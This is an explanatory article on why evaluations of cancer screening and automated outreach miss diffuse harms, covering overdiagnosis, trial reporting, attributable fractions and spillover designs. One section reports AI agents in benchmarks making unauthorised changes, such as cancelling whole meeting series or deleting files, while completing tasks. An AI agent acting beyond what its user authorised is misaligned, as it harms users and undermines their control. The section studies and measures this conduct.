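# Measuring the hidden harms of automated screening and outreach

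## Mass screening, automated outreach and the harms their evaluations leave out

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms of a disease, in the hope of finding it early enough for treatment to work better. According to WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), a cancer screening programme aims either to reduce illness and deaths through early treatment, as in breast screening, or to reduce the number of cancers by treating their precursors, as in cervical and colorectal screening. Automated outreach works similarly, with software doing the first sorting. The software scores health records, ward measurements, photographs or sounds, and contacts a person or alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Hospitals use this software to flag patients who are getting worse, phone apps rate moles for signs of skin cancer, and some police forces respond to alerts from microphones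 that detect gunfire.

Officials usually judge these programmes by a success metric, such as the number of cancers detected or the time staff take to respond to an alert. The harms are harder to see because many of them are diffuse, meaning they are spread so thinly over many people that they show up as a higher rate in a group rather than as identifiable cases. For example, the radiation from a single chest scan will almost certainly not harm the person scanned, but hundreds of thousands of scans may cause some cancers, and no doctor will be able to tell which cancers the scans caused.

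### One person's way through a programme

*The Harms of Screening* (Harris, Sheridan and colleagues, 2014) works through the example of lung cancer screening by low-dose CT, an X-ray scan that images the lungs in slices. Most of the figures below come from that paper, which took them from the National Lung Screening Trial in the United States, the largest trial of the method at the time. The patient is an invented 60-year-old woman who smoked heavily for decades.

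In automated outreach, software picks patients from a medical practice's records and sends them letters they did not ask for, which some will throw away. For people whom a programme only contacts, the harm is slight: a little time, some worry, and for smokers perhaps guilt or shame. Harris and colleagues thought guilt or shame plausible but found no study of either in lung screening.

If she attends, she receives a dose of radiation. A person who goes every year from 55 to 79 could have 25 scans, plus more if one of them shows something. The test can also miss a cancer and delay its diagnosis. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* describes this error as rarer than a false alarm.

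Her scan shows a six-millimetre nodule, and the radiologist flags it. If the nodule is an old scar, the result is a false positive, meaning a flag or positive test in someone without the condition sought. In the American trial, 39.1% of people in the CT group had at least one positive result over three yearly rounds, and 96.4% of the positive results were false. The usual advice for a nodule that size is to repeat the scan at intervals to see whether it grows. Harris and colleagues found no research on how that long wait affects people.

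A flag can set off a follow-up cascade, a chain of visits, tests and procedures. Healthcare Finance News' *'Care cascades,' or unwarranted tests, show hidden costs* gives an example from outside screening. A man has a routine heart tracing before cataract surgery, and it looks slightly odd. He has a stress test, then a catheter into the heart, and the heart turns out to be fine. In the survey behind that article, *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings (2019)*, 99% of 991 American internists reported having seen such cascades. The survey does not measure how often patients enter them, and the lung trial is more useful for that. Almost everyone with a positive result had further imaging, 2.2% had a biopsy and 4.2% had a surgical procedure. Serious complications were uncommon, at roughly 1.4%, but they affected almost twice as many participants as had their lives extended by screening.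 More than 10% of those screened also had an incidental finding on the first scan, a sign of some other possible illness, which can start a separate cascade.

Suppose instead that the biopsy finds cancer. The result is correct, but it may do her no good. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real condition that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. If her tumour grows so slowly that she would have died of heart failure at 78 without noticing it, the programme has overdiagnosed her.

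Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* that people often confuse overdiagnosis with a false positive. A false positive is a wrong result that a further test can correct. Overdiagnosis is a correct result that does not help the patient, and no further test will reveal it, because doctors cannot tell at diagnosis whether a cancer is harmless or would have caused illness. They treat both. The woman with the scar eventually hears that she is well, but the overdiagnosed woman loses part of a lung and may always believe that screening saved her.

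How often this happens in lung screening is less settled than it looked in 2014, when Harris and colleagues put the share at 20% to 25% of cancers diagnosed via screening. That estimate was probably too high. *Targeting lung cancer screening to individuals at greatest risk* reports that, with longer follow-up, researchers cut one estimate for the American trial from as much as 18.5% to about 3%. It also gives an upper range of 8.9% to 19.7% for NELSON, another trial of CT screening.

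Early treatment also harms people whose cancer is dangerous but whom it does not save. Harris and colleagues estimated that screening delays death for only 20% of the people who would otherwise die of lung cancer. The other 80% die when they would have without screening, but spend longer as cancer patients.

All of these people at least appear in the programme's records, but the records don't include a man who sees his doctor about a cough and waits an extra week for a scan because the radiologist is busy with small nodules from screening. His loss is an example of displaced care, which is care or attention that other people lose or wait longer for because staff are handling the programme's flags. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, argue that overtreatment draws health professionals away from the most severely ill, but they do not quantify this. False alerts can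 also displace care on a hospital ward when they call a nurse from one bed to another.

### A taxonomy of harms

Harris and colleagues could not find a general classification of screening harms, so they made one. They gathered candidate harms from systematic reviews, other published work and informal conversations with clinicians and patients, then took the draft to local and national experts. They defined harm as any negative effect that patients or those close to them perceive as a result of screening, compared with not screening. They sorted these harms into four domains and checked what research existed on each for lung screening.

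| Domain | What it covers | Evidence found for lung screening |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harms | Discomfort, complications, radiation, side effects of treatment | Estimates of frequency; nothing on how heavily the follow-up procedures weigh on patients |
| Psychological harms | Anxiety, depression, fear of the particular disease, the effect of being labelled ill | 13 publications from 11 studies, all with limitations |
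| Financial strain | Worry and strained relationships over actual or expected costs | No studies |
| Opportunity costs | Exercise, other medical care, work or family time that the patient gives up | No studies |

Physical harm mostly comes from something done to the patient, but psychological harm can arise at any step, often from news alone. Screening benefits only people for whom every step works, from test to effective treatment, while harms occur at separate steps and add up. An evaluator who looks only at the last step will therefore see all of the benefit but only a fraction of the harm.

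Some clinicians told Harris and colleagues that the scheme overemphasized psychological harm, and others said that harms simply have to be accepted to get the benefits. Harris and colleagues replied to the first group that a harm's effect on a population depends on how common it is as well as how much it affects each person, so a mild harm that reaches a third of participants cannot be dismissed in advance. They told the second group that nobody can know whether the benefits justify the harms until someone has added up the harms. This seems right, whether or not lung screening is a good idea.

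The scheme's inventors acknowledged a gap in it. Because it starts from the patient who goes through screening, it omits strain on the medical system, and so it leaves out the man with the cough. They also left out a vaguer social harm, which is that healthy people who are constantly screened may come to think of themselves as unwell.

### What cancer screening trials counted

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who is offered screening, is the best opportunity to measure these harms. In *Quantification of harms in cancer screening trials* (2013), Heleno, Thomsen and colleagues checked how often investigators had measured them. They looked for randomised trials that tested whether screening reduces cancer incidence, deaths from the cancer or deaths from all causes. They started with the reference lists of reviews by Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews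 of medical evidence, and then searched databases up to 2012. They identified 63 trials from 4,590 titles, and 57 of the trials had published at least one article with data on both the screened and the control group. These trials covered ten screening methods and more than 3.4 million participants.

Two reviewers, who could not see the articles' authors, journal or year, then looked for seven outcomes. A trial counted as reporting an outcome if at least one of its articles named the harm and gave numbers or rates for both groups. The reviewers accepted any definition of the harm that the investigators used.

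| Outcome | Trials that quantified it | Share of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals because of adverse events | 1 | 2% |
| False positives | 2 | 4% |
| Overdiagnosis | 4 | 7% |
| Psychosocial consequences | 5 | 9% |
| Physical complications | 11 | 19% |
| Invasive follow-up procedures | 27 | 47% |
| Deaths from all causes | 34 | 60% |

Most of the trials (89%) reported deaths from the cancer being screened for, the usual measure of success. Harms took up a median of 12% of the space in the results sections.

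The 4% for false positives counts only trials that reported them for both groups, but people in an unscreened control group have no test and so cannot have a false positive. When Heleno and colleagues also accepted figures for the screened group alone, the share rose to 32%, which is the fairer number. Some of the trials could not have detected overdiagnosis because they were too short or compared two kinds of screening. Twelve trials had extended follow-up, an unscreened control group and more cancers in the screened group, so they had the data to quantify it, but only two did.

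Later reviewers found much the same in the evidence summaries that doctors and policymakers rely on. Johansson, Borys and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing harms of screening*, examined 47 Cochrane reviews of screening. Overdiagnosis came up in 6 of the 39 reviews where it was relevant, and psychosocial consequences in 30 of 47. The GRADE Working Group (2020), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, highlighted Johansson and colleagues' finding that 67% of the summary tables listed no harms. For bowel cancer, Bie, Martiny and colleagues (2025), in *Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening*, listed 17 types of physical harm and found that 24 randomised trials reported a median of four of them and 16 systematic reviews a median of three. Most of those trials enrolled their participants before Heleno's paper came out, so they offer little evidence of whether investigators have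 since improved, but they do show that the evidence now in use still has the same gaps.

### Trials of AI systems

Most AI trials are recent, so their investigators could have learned from this. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, compared 65 of them with a reporting checklist written for such trials. The median trial satisfied 90% of the items, but the reporting of harms was among the weaker points. The item on analysing the system's errors scored 77%, with "not applicable" counted as a pass, and an error analysis does not count harm to patients. The median trial had 186 participants, far too few to reveal a harm that affects one person in a thousand.

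Two reviews from October 2026 looked at AI tools that advise clinicians in primary care. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, appraised ten studies and found that investigators "rarely prespecified or quantified" harms such as overdiagnosis, false positives and the burden of alerts. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found 11 studies, two of which had named safety outcomes in advance. The available safety information mainly concerned technical malfunctions and patient-reported side effects. No study recorded how often clinicians followed or overrode the software. Four studies appear in both reviews, so the reviews are not fully independent.

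In one of the four, a randomised trial with 22,641 participants, software that reads heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%. That is a good result by the usual success metric, but a count of diagnoses cannot distinguish patients who may have gained years from early treatment from those who might never have developed symptoms. Jain and colleagues rated the evidence on case-finding lower partly for this reason.

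Neither review used Heleno's counting rule, so the percentages cannot be compared directly, and both reviews cover only primary care. Looking at AI trials more widely, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) found in preliminary searches that reports often did not mention adverse events (*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). This evidence suggests that practice has not changed much.

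### Why the harms go uncounted

Evaluations leave out some harms partly because those harms take time to measure. Piessens and colleagues note that measuring overdiagnosis requires long monitoring and reliable disease registers. The studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed lasted between about one month and twelve months. Some harms of AI tools may also be slow to appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* warns that effects such as loss of skill and over-reliance may emerge only after sustained use or once the tool is gone.

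Screening services also lack much of the data needed to measure these harms. A service knows whom it invited and what the scan showed, but the biopsy is in a hospital's files, nobody records the sleepless nights, and the service never sees the queue in which the man with the cough is waiting. In some of the trials in Heleno's review, the investigators had no contact with the control group and took their data from registries. This probably explains much of the pattern in the table above, where the two best-reported outcomes, deaths and invasive procedures, are ones that registries and hospitals record anyway. Measuring distress requires asking people about it, including those in the control group.

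Often nobody notices the harm that an automated system causes. The protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial of an AI alert in four hospitals, with more careful safety arrangements than most. Staff record adverse events on a form, and a monitoring board reviews them. The hospitals' regular conferences on deaths and cardiac arrests can also report any case that raises concern, and the protocol gives disruption of ward work as an example. But the investigators expect adverse events to be rare and to reflect the patients' underlying illness, and almost every route to the board depends on someone noticing a case. If an alert took staff away from the patient in the next bed for ten minutes, that would not come up at a conference on deaths.

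Reports to regulators have the same weakness. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm. Nobody knows how many patients those devices had assessed, or how many harms went unnoticed, so the rate of harm among patients can't be worked out from the 16%.

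## Why individual records cannot show who was harmed

Fuller incident reporting would capture more recognisable harms, such as a lung that collapses during a biopsy. It would still miss most harms that look like ordinary bad luck, and most overdiagnosis, which looks like successful treatment. Ten years after surgery, an overdiagnosed patient's file may be identical to that of a patient whose life the operation saved. *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening* (Orlandi, Rolli and Pastorino, 2025) points out that researchers can therefore estimate the rate of overdiagnosis only for a population.

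Individual records also cannot show whether a programme harmed people it never flagged. Someone who phones a clinic while staff are working through automated flags may wait twenty minutes instead of ten. Neither the caller nor the clinic knows how long the wait would have been without the programme. If the delay makes the illness worse, the notes will record that the patient got worse, but not that the programme contributed.

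### The outcome nobody observes

A programme harms someone if they fare worse with it than they would have fared without it at the same time. Only one of these outcomes happens, so *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) treats estimating causal effects as a missing-data problem. A single case usually offers no objective way to determine the missing outcome. Höfler's exception is a shooting in which experts can match the bullet in the body to a particular gun. Even then, the victim might have died of heart failure at the moment of the shot, though an autopsy can check that.

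Some harms of screening can be traced to their cause. If a colonoscope tears the bowel of a healthy man, an investigator can work back through the hospital's records to the letter that invited him. This needs no comparison group and shows staff what to fix. It also works better than comparing overall rates when an injury is rare and distinctive, because a complication that affects one person in 50,000 may be too rare to change those rates noticeably. But tracing works only if the cause leaves evidence. A heart attack that follows a delayed appointment looks like any other heart attack, and the log of the system that caused the delay has no entry for the patient.

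Evaluators can estimate harm by comparing rates, even if nothing in an individual record shows that the programme caused the harm. They compare how often an outcome occurs among people who had the programme and among similar people who did not, and attribute the difference to the programme. This gives a number of extra events but does not identify the people affected. Höfler adds that the result is an average effect, and that it is sound only if the two groups are interchangeable, meaning that each would have fared as the other did if they had swapped places.

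Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that evaluators should judge automated decision systems by their effects on people's outcomes, because introducing one amounts to a change of policy. In one of their examples, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Nobody could tell from the graduates' files which of them would not have graduated without the scheme. Harms spread thinly across many people are just as hard to trace, and the people running a programme have less reason to look for them than for benefits.

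### Five hundred events among 20,500

Suppose an automated programme contacts one million people, of whom 20,000 (2%) would have had an emergency admission within the year anyway. The programme adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk, perhaps because its flags crowd out routine appointments, and so causes another 500 admissions. If the people are alike and the extra risk falls evenly on them, each of the 20,500 admissions has about a 2.4% chance of being one of the extra 500.

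This share is the excess fraction, which epidemiologists also call the attributable fraction among the exposed. The general formula uses the risk ratio, RR, which is the risk with the programme divided by the risk without it:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

In the example RR is 2.05% divided by 2%, or 1.025, and 0.025 divided by 1.025 gives 2.4% again.

If a panel of doctors reviewed all 20,500 admissions and asked whether the programme probably caused each one, it should answer "no" every time, because the chance is always 2.4%. The panel would be right in 20,000 cases, but its report would put the number of people harmed at zero instead of 500. More careful reviewing would not help, because each verdict is reasonable given what the panel can know, and the error comes from adding the verdicts up to get a total.

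Some courts apply a similar test to individual claims. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites American litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court required evidence of a doubled risk, the point at which the excess fraction reaches 50%. The programme in the example would have to cause 20,000 extra admissions before any one patient could pass that test.

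Real excess fractions can be much larger than 2.4%. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* followed women who did and did not attend a screening programme. After adjustment for two sources of bias, the screened women were 1.19 times as likely as the others to be diagnosed with breast cancer, which gives an excess fraction of 16% (range 8% to 24%). On that estimate, about one in six of the cancers diagnosed in screened women was extra, but none of the women diagnosed can tell from her own file whether hers was.

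### Reading the fraction as a probability

The probability of causation is the chance that a person who had the event with the programme would have escaped it without the programme. The excess fraction of 2.4% in the example does not, by itself, mean there is a 2.4% chance that the programme caused a particular patient's admission. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, described equating the two measures without qualification as one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and one that had entered judicial precedents and legislation. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that the excess fraction equals the probability of causation only under two conditions.

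The first condition is that there is no confounding, meaning that the groups do not differ in some other way that affects the outcome. The breast screening figures above may not meet this condition. In the same adjusted analysis, screened women's risk of dying from breast cancer was only 0.37 times that of unscreened women. A benefit that large is probably due in part to other differences between women who accept an invitation and women who don't, which could also distort the figure for extra diagnoses.

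The second condition is that the programme never prevents the event in anyone. This will often be false, because screening and outreach programmes exist to prevent such events. A programme that causes some admissions through delay may avert others by catching illness early, and the totals show only the net effect. All three programmes in this table would produce the same data, with 20,500 admissions where 20,000 were expected.

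| Admissions caused | Admissions prevented | Net change | Chance that the programme caused a given admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | +500 | 2.4% |
| 3,500 | 3,000 | +500 | 17.1% |
| 20,500 | 20,000 | +500 | 100% |

The last row is medically absurd, but the totals do not rule it out. So when prevention is possible, the excess fraction is only a lower bound. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) also gives an upper bound, which is the share of people without the programme who did not have the event, divided by the share of people with the programme who did, or 100% if that is smaller. Here, 98% divided by 2.05% is far above 1, so the data allow anything from 2.4% to 100%. A risk ratio below 2 is therefore weak evidence against an individual claim. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) states that a ratio above 2 implies that causation is more likely than not, but a ratio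 below 2 does not imply the reverse.

Information about subgroups can narrow the range, sometimes dramatically. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a treatment lowers the overall risk of an event from 45% to 25%. The risk falls from 80% to 10% in half of the population and rises from 10% to 40% in the other half. If 100 people from each half take the treatment, 50 of them have the event, 10 from the first half and 40 from the second. At least 30 of those 40 would not have had it without the treatment. So the treatment caused at least 60% of the events among people who took it, even though it reduced the total. An evaluator who had only the overall rates would have judged the treatment a success and seen no sign of harm.

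Even when a programme prevents no admissions, the chance that it caused a particular admission can differ between subgroups. Suppose all 500 extra admissions in the worked example were among 50,000 people with heart failure, who would otherwise have had the same 2% risk as everyone else. This group would have 1,500 admissions instead of 1,000, so each would have a one in three chance of being extra. The other 19,000 admissions would have no chance of being extra. The average would still be 2.4%, but that figure would be wrong for every individual admission. For this reason, *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smokers with lung cancer, accepts the formula as a lower bound only if nothing distinguishes the claimant from the group in the study.

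Counting deaths at the end of a study can also miss harm that only makes a death happen sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with an imaginary cohort of two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and the unexposed twin dies later but still before the study ends. The other pair survives. Each group has one death in two people, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, although the exposure brought a death forward. Delayed care could easily cause this kind of harm. If a longer wait shortens a frail patient's life by six months, and the evaluator counts deaths only after two years, the comparison may not show the loss.

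These objections apply to statements about individuals, and most of them do not affect the group figure. If the comparison is fair, the programme in the example added a net 500 admissions, even if we cannot identify the people affected. It may have caused many more than 500 and prevented some others, which is a reason to break results down by subgroup and to look at when events happened as well as how many there were.

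### Deaths credited to the wrong cause

Recording a death from cancer takes more interpretation than recording an emergency admission, because someone has to decide what the person died of. Most cancer screening trials compare deaths from the cancer they screen for, so their results depend on these judgements about individual cases. William Black, David Haggstrom and Gilbert Welch identified two biases that can result (Dartmouth Medical School, 2002).

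Sticky-diagnosis bias makes screening look worse than it is. Screening finds more cancers, so more people in the screened group have a cancer diagnosis when they die, and doctors may blame the cancer for deaths it did not cause. Slippery-linkage bias makes screening look better than it is, because deaths that result from screening are not connected with the programme. For example, if a man dies of a blood clot after surgery for a cancer that screening found, the death certificate may give the clot as the cause. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* notes that counting deaths from all causes avoids both biases but has very low statistical power.

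Signs of sticky diagnosis also appear outside trials. Deaths recorded as prostate cancer in the Nordic countries peaked after doctors there began using the PSA blood test. *Considerable decline in prostate cancer mortality in Nordic countries after 2000* suggests that misattribution among the oldest men may have contributed to the peak, since death certificates are least reliable above the age of 85. Misattribution in this group does not explain the later decline, or at least not most of it, because the decline was even steeper when the researchers excluded men over 85.

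Trial investigators can reduce the bias by hiding from reviewers which group a dead person belonged to, but this is difficult. In the CAP trial, which assigned more than 550 British general practices either to offer PSA tests or to carry on as usual, researchers briefly summarised each case for a committee of doctors. Williams, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death*, tested whether the summaries concealed each man's group by asking the reviewers to guess it. At first, the reviewers guessed correctly in 68% of assessments of men from the control group and wrongly in only 2%, because a missing PSA result or advanced disease at diagnosis revealed the group.

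The researchers then tightened the rules. They left each man's age at diagnosis out of the closing summary, gave dates by month instead of by day, and cut the list of PSA readings to the few that mattered. Reviewers then guessed "control" for 46% of the cases in each group, so that guess no longer indicated which group a man was in. The early breast cancer trials had no such safeguards, and critics complained that the reviewers in those trials knew which women had attended screening.

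Masking guards against reviewers' beliefs about screening, so it helps mainly with sticky diagnosis and less with slippery linkage. The CAP committee reviewed men who had a prostate cancer diagnosis or whose death certificates listed a possibly related cause. A man who had a false positive and died of an infection after the biopsy might fit neither category.

If many deaths were missed this way, the screened groups would have extra deaths from other causes. *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lei, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the rates in 17 trials with 1.3 million participants. Deaths from causes other than the target cancer were 0.2% higher with screening, with a range from 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher. The trials therefore show no sign of a large hidden toll, but it took more than a million people to get a range that narrow, and the figure pools very different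 kinds of screening.

This is more reassuring for some cancers than for others. Lei and colleagues calculated that preventing a fifth of deaths from the target cancer would lower total deaths by 5.1% in the lung trials and 1.6% in the breast trials. Both reductions would outweigh a 0.9% rise in other deaths. For bowel and prostate screening, the corresponding reductions are about 0.7% and 0.8%, so a harm too small for the pooled trials to exclude could still cancel the benefit. Lei and colleagues interpret their result as good evidence that screening saves lives, which seems fair for lung and breast screening but somewhat too strong for bowel and prostate screening.

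### Side effects of AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents, software that takes a series of actions towards a goal, have their own definition of a side effect. In their early experiments, they could rerun the same situation in a simulator with the agent doing nothing and see what would have happened without its actions. Medical researchers can never observe the equivalent outcome for a treated patient.

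The early work dates from the late 2010s and mostly concerned agents in small grid worlds. In a standard example, a robot carrying a box across a room knocks over a vase because nobody told it the vase mattered. Researchers defined the side effect as the difference between the world after the robot acted and a baseline, often the world in which the robot had stayed still. They then subtracted a penalty for that difference, called an impact measure, from the robot's reward.

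Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline. Breaking a vase brings a high penalty because the agent can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is intact. The penalty for opening a door is small because the agent can close it again. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It gives the agent a set of extra goals that it does not pursue, and the penalty grows with how much an action raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing.

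The choice of baseline matters as much in both methods as the choice of comparison group does in a trial. If the baseline is the starting state, both methods penalise the robot for changes that would have happened anyway, much as a crude before-and-after study counts the effects of a bad flu season as effects of the programme.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of office agents, replaces the baseline used in earlier work with a list of permissions. It tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. A program then checked the log of the agent's actions and counted any change not on the list as collateral damage, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user had asked to cancel one.

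Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, ranging from 5.5% to 25.9% depending on the model. The paper's headline figure is that 12.8% of successful runs also contained such a change. That overstates the point a little, because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and had no goal to fail, so runs on them counted as successes automatically. On the other 156 tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change was 4.1%. This is still a gap in the usual success metric, which would have counted all of those runs as successes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which deals with coding agents, calls the same pattern "harmful success" and warns that users may be so reassured by a finished task that they don't notice the deleted files.

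Scores like these are useful, but *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that it measures breaches of permission, not "realized harm". An unauthorised comment on a ticket may hurt nobody. Agents can also do harm while staying within their permissions, which matters more here. Suppose 10,000 patients each ask an agent to book the earliest appointment at a local clinic. Every booking is authorised, and no log shows a breach. But people who telephone in the morning, as they always have, now find the early slots gone and wait three days longer.

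A sandbox test would not show the harm to telephone callers, because each run starts with a fresh copy of one user's mailbox or calendar and includes no one else in the queue. An impact measure with an inaction baseline would also miss it unless the simulation included the callers, and even then a single agent's effect on them would be close to zero. The live system's action log would be complete and accurate but would contain nothing about the callers. Finding the harm would require comparing how long callers wait at clinics where patients use such agents with how long they wait at similar clinics where patients don't.

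## Choosing whom to follow and what to compare

Comparing callers' waits works only if some clinics still lack the programme and someone recorded waits before it started. Evaluators can usually arrange both before launch but often can't arrange either afterwards. They therefore need to decide in advance whom to follow, which harms to count, what to compare the programme with and how long to keep counting.

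### Planning before launch

The outreach programme in the worked example contacts a million people, and its flags may crowd out routine appointments. To find everyone it could affect, an evaluator can draw a program logic model, a diagram that Liu and colleagues borrow from research on social programmes. It connects an organisation's resources, such as staff and data, with its activities and their short-term and long-term outcomes. For each resource, the evaluator asks who else depends on it. The outreach programme uses appointments, telephone lines and nurses' time, so the list of people affected should include patients who phone the clinic themselves. If flags lead to scans, it should also include patients of other clinics that share the scanner.

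The evaluator should choose whom to follow from a register that would exist with or without the programme, such as the list of everyone registered with a clinic on launch day. Following only diagnosed patients can make a useless programme look good. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 20 of the patients die. An alert then adds 50 mild cases who would have recovered unnoticed. Now 20 of 150 die, so the death rate falls from 20% to 13% although nobody is better off. In *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) suspect that this explains some or even all of the large falls in mortality in earlier before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts.

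Each group on the list needs at least one named harm, with a definition and a data source that records it the same way with and without the programme. Many evaluations don't do this. Of the 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened to patients, and the rest mostly tested how well the software predicted. Naming the harms in advance also reduces the risk of false discoveries. If a programme has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes and the evaluator tests them all at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference is 64%.

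Evaluators should compare the programme with whatever the organisation would really do without the software. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", and it is often a simple manual rule. If nurses would otherwise have phoned every patient over 75, the evaluator should compare the programme with those calls, which also take up nurses' time.

The slowest harm on the list should determine the length of follow-up. Delays show up within weeks, but an infection caused by unnecessary antibiotics may take months to appear, and overdiagnosis takes years. Follow-up should also count deaths after discharge. A large trial of sepsis alerts counted only deaths in hospital within 90 days, so a patient who went home on day five and died on day ten counted as a survivor. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* reasonably criticises this choice,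 because treating a critically ill patient succeeds only if the patient is still alive months later.

### The main designs

| Design | How it works | Can it show delays for people who were never flagged? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | Chance decides which patients the programme covers | No, if both groups share staff | Staff treat both groups |
| Cluster randomisation | Chance decides which wards, clinics or districts have the programme | Yes | Needs many clusters |
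| Two-stage randomisation | Chance sets the share of people covered in each cluster, then picks the people | Yes, and how the delay grows with the share | Needs many clusters, some with no programme |
| Stepped-wedge rollout | All clusters eventually start, in an order set by chance | Yes | Effects are hard to separate from changes over time |
| Staggered rollout with difference-in-differences | Clusters start at different dates for other reasons | Yes, if trends would otherwise have matched | Early starters may differ from late ones |
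| Before-and-after comparison | The same places, before and after launch | Only if nothing else changed | Anything else that did change |

Randomising individuals gives the most information per person, but it assumes that treating one person does not change another person's outcome. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference, and a shared queue is one of the most common causes. For example, individual randomisation suits a phone app for checking moles unless the app's users fill the local skin clinics and lengthen the wait for other patients.

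Suppose patients at a clinic normally wait 10 days for an appointment. An evaluator randomises half of them to automated outreach, flagged patients fill the appointment book, and everyone now waits 13 days. The trial shows no delay because its data don't include the original 10-day wait. The result can be even more misleading if flagged patients have priority and wait 9 days while the others wait 15. The trial then appears to show that outreach shortens waits by six days, when it shortened one group's wait by one day and lengthened the other's by five.

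Interference through a shared queue also depends on the size of the programme. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, modelled programmes in which a limited number of staff help people who need it at unpredictable times. Their main example is Keheala, a Kenyan service that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medicine and has a support worker contact those who stop confirming that they have taken it. If the number of staff is fixed, the benefit per patient starts to shrink once enrolment passes a threshold. Enrolling more people therefore first raises the trial's chance of detecting a benefit and then lowers it. Harm to other people in the queue should similarly grow once staff are overstretched, so a small pilot with staff to spare may find none even if the full programme would cause plenty. Boutilier and colleagues recommend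 that investigators report the level of service during a trial along with its results, which seems essential when measuring harms.

If there is only one clinic or call centre, the evaluator can randomise periods of time. In this switchback design, the programme is randomly turned on or off each week, so everyone in the queue has the same conditions at the same time. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), a paper on internet traffic, recommends the design but warns of carryover from one interval to the next. A backlog from a week with the programme on would lengthen waits in the following week with it off, making the delay caused by the programme look smaller. The usual analysis also treats each interval as roughly one data point, so a year of weekly switches gives about 52, however many patients attend. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) adds that switching everyone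 together helps to account for interference in a busy service.

### Two-stage randomisation

When there are many clinics, the better remedy for interference is to randomise twice. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) quotes an early proposal by Philipson (2000), who wanted to separate the "private" effect of a treatment on the person who receives it from its "external" effect on others. Researchers first randomly choose what share of people the programme will cover in each area, including none in some areas, and then randomly choose which people in each area to cover.

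The best-known example comes from France. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a scheme in which private agencies gave intensive help to young, educated job seekers. The study covered nearly 30,000 people in 235 local labour markets. The researchers randomly assigned each market to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible people, then chose at random whom to offer it to. J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* gives the results after eight months, which allow three comparisons.

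| Who is compared | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
|---|---|
| People offered help, with others in the same area | +2.5 percentage points |
| People not offered help in programme areas, with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| People offered help, with people in areas without the programme (the sum of the two rows above) | +0.4 points |

Researchers running an ordinary trial would have seen only the first row and concluded that the scheme worked. Most of the apparent gain came from other job seekers doing worse. In areas with extremely competitive job markets, people not offered help were 7.7 points less likely to find work than those in areas without the scheme. The gains for people offered help disappeared within a year, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the scheme had "very little net benefits".

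The overall benefit was also low because only 35% of those offered help took it up. The other 65% still counted in the treated group but had to compete with the people receiving help. The same problem arises in health programmes, where someone who throws away a screening letter still has to wait behind those who respond.

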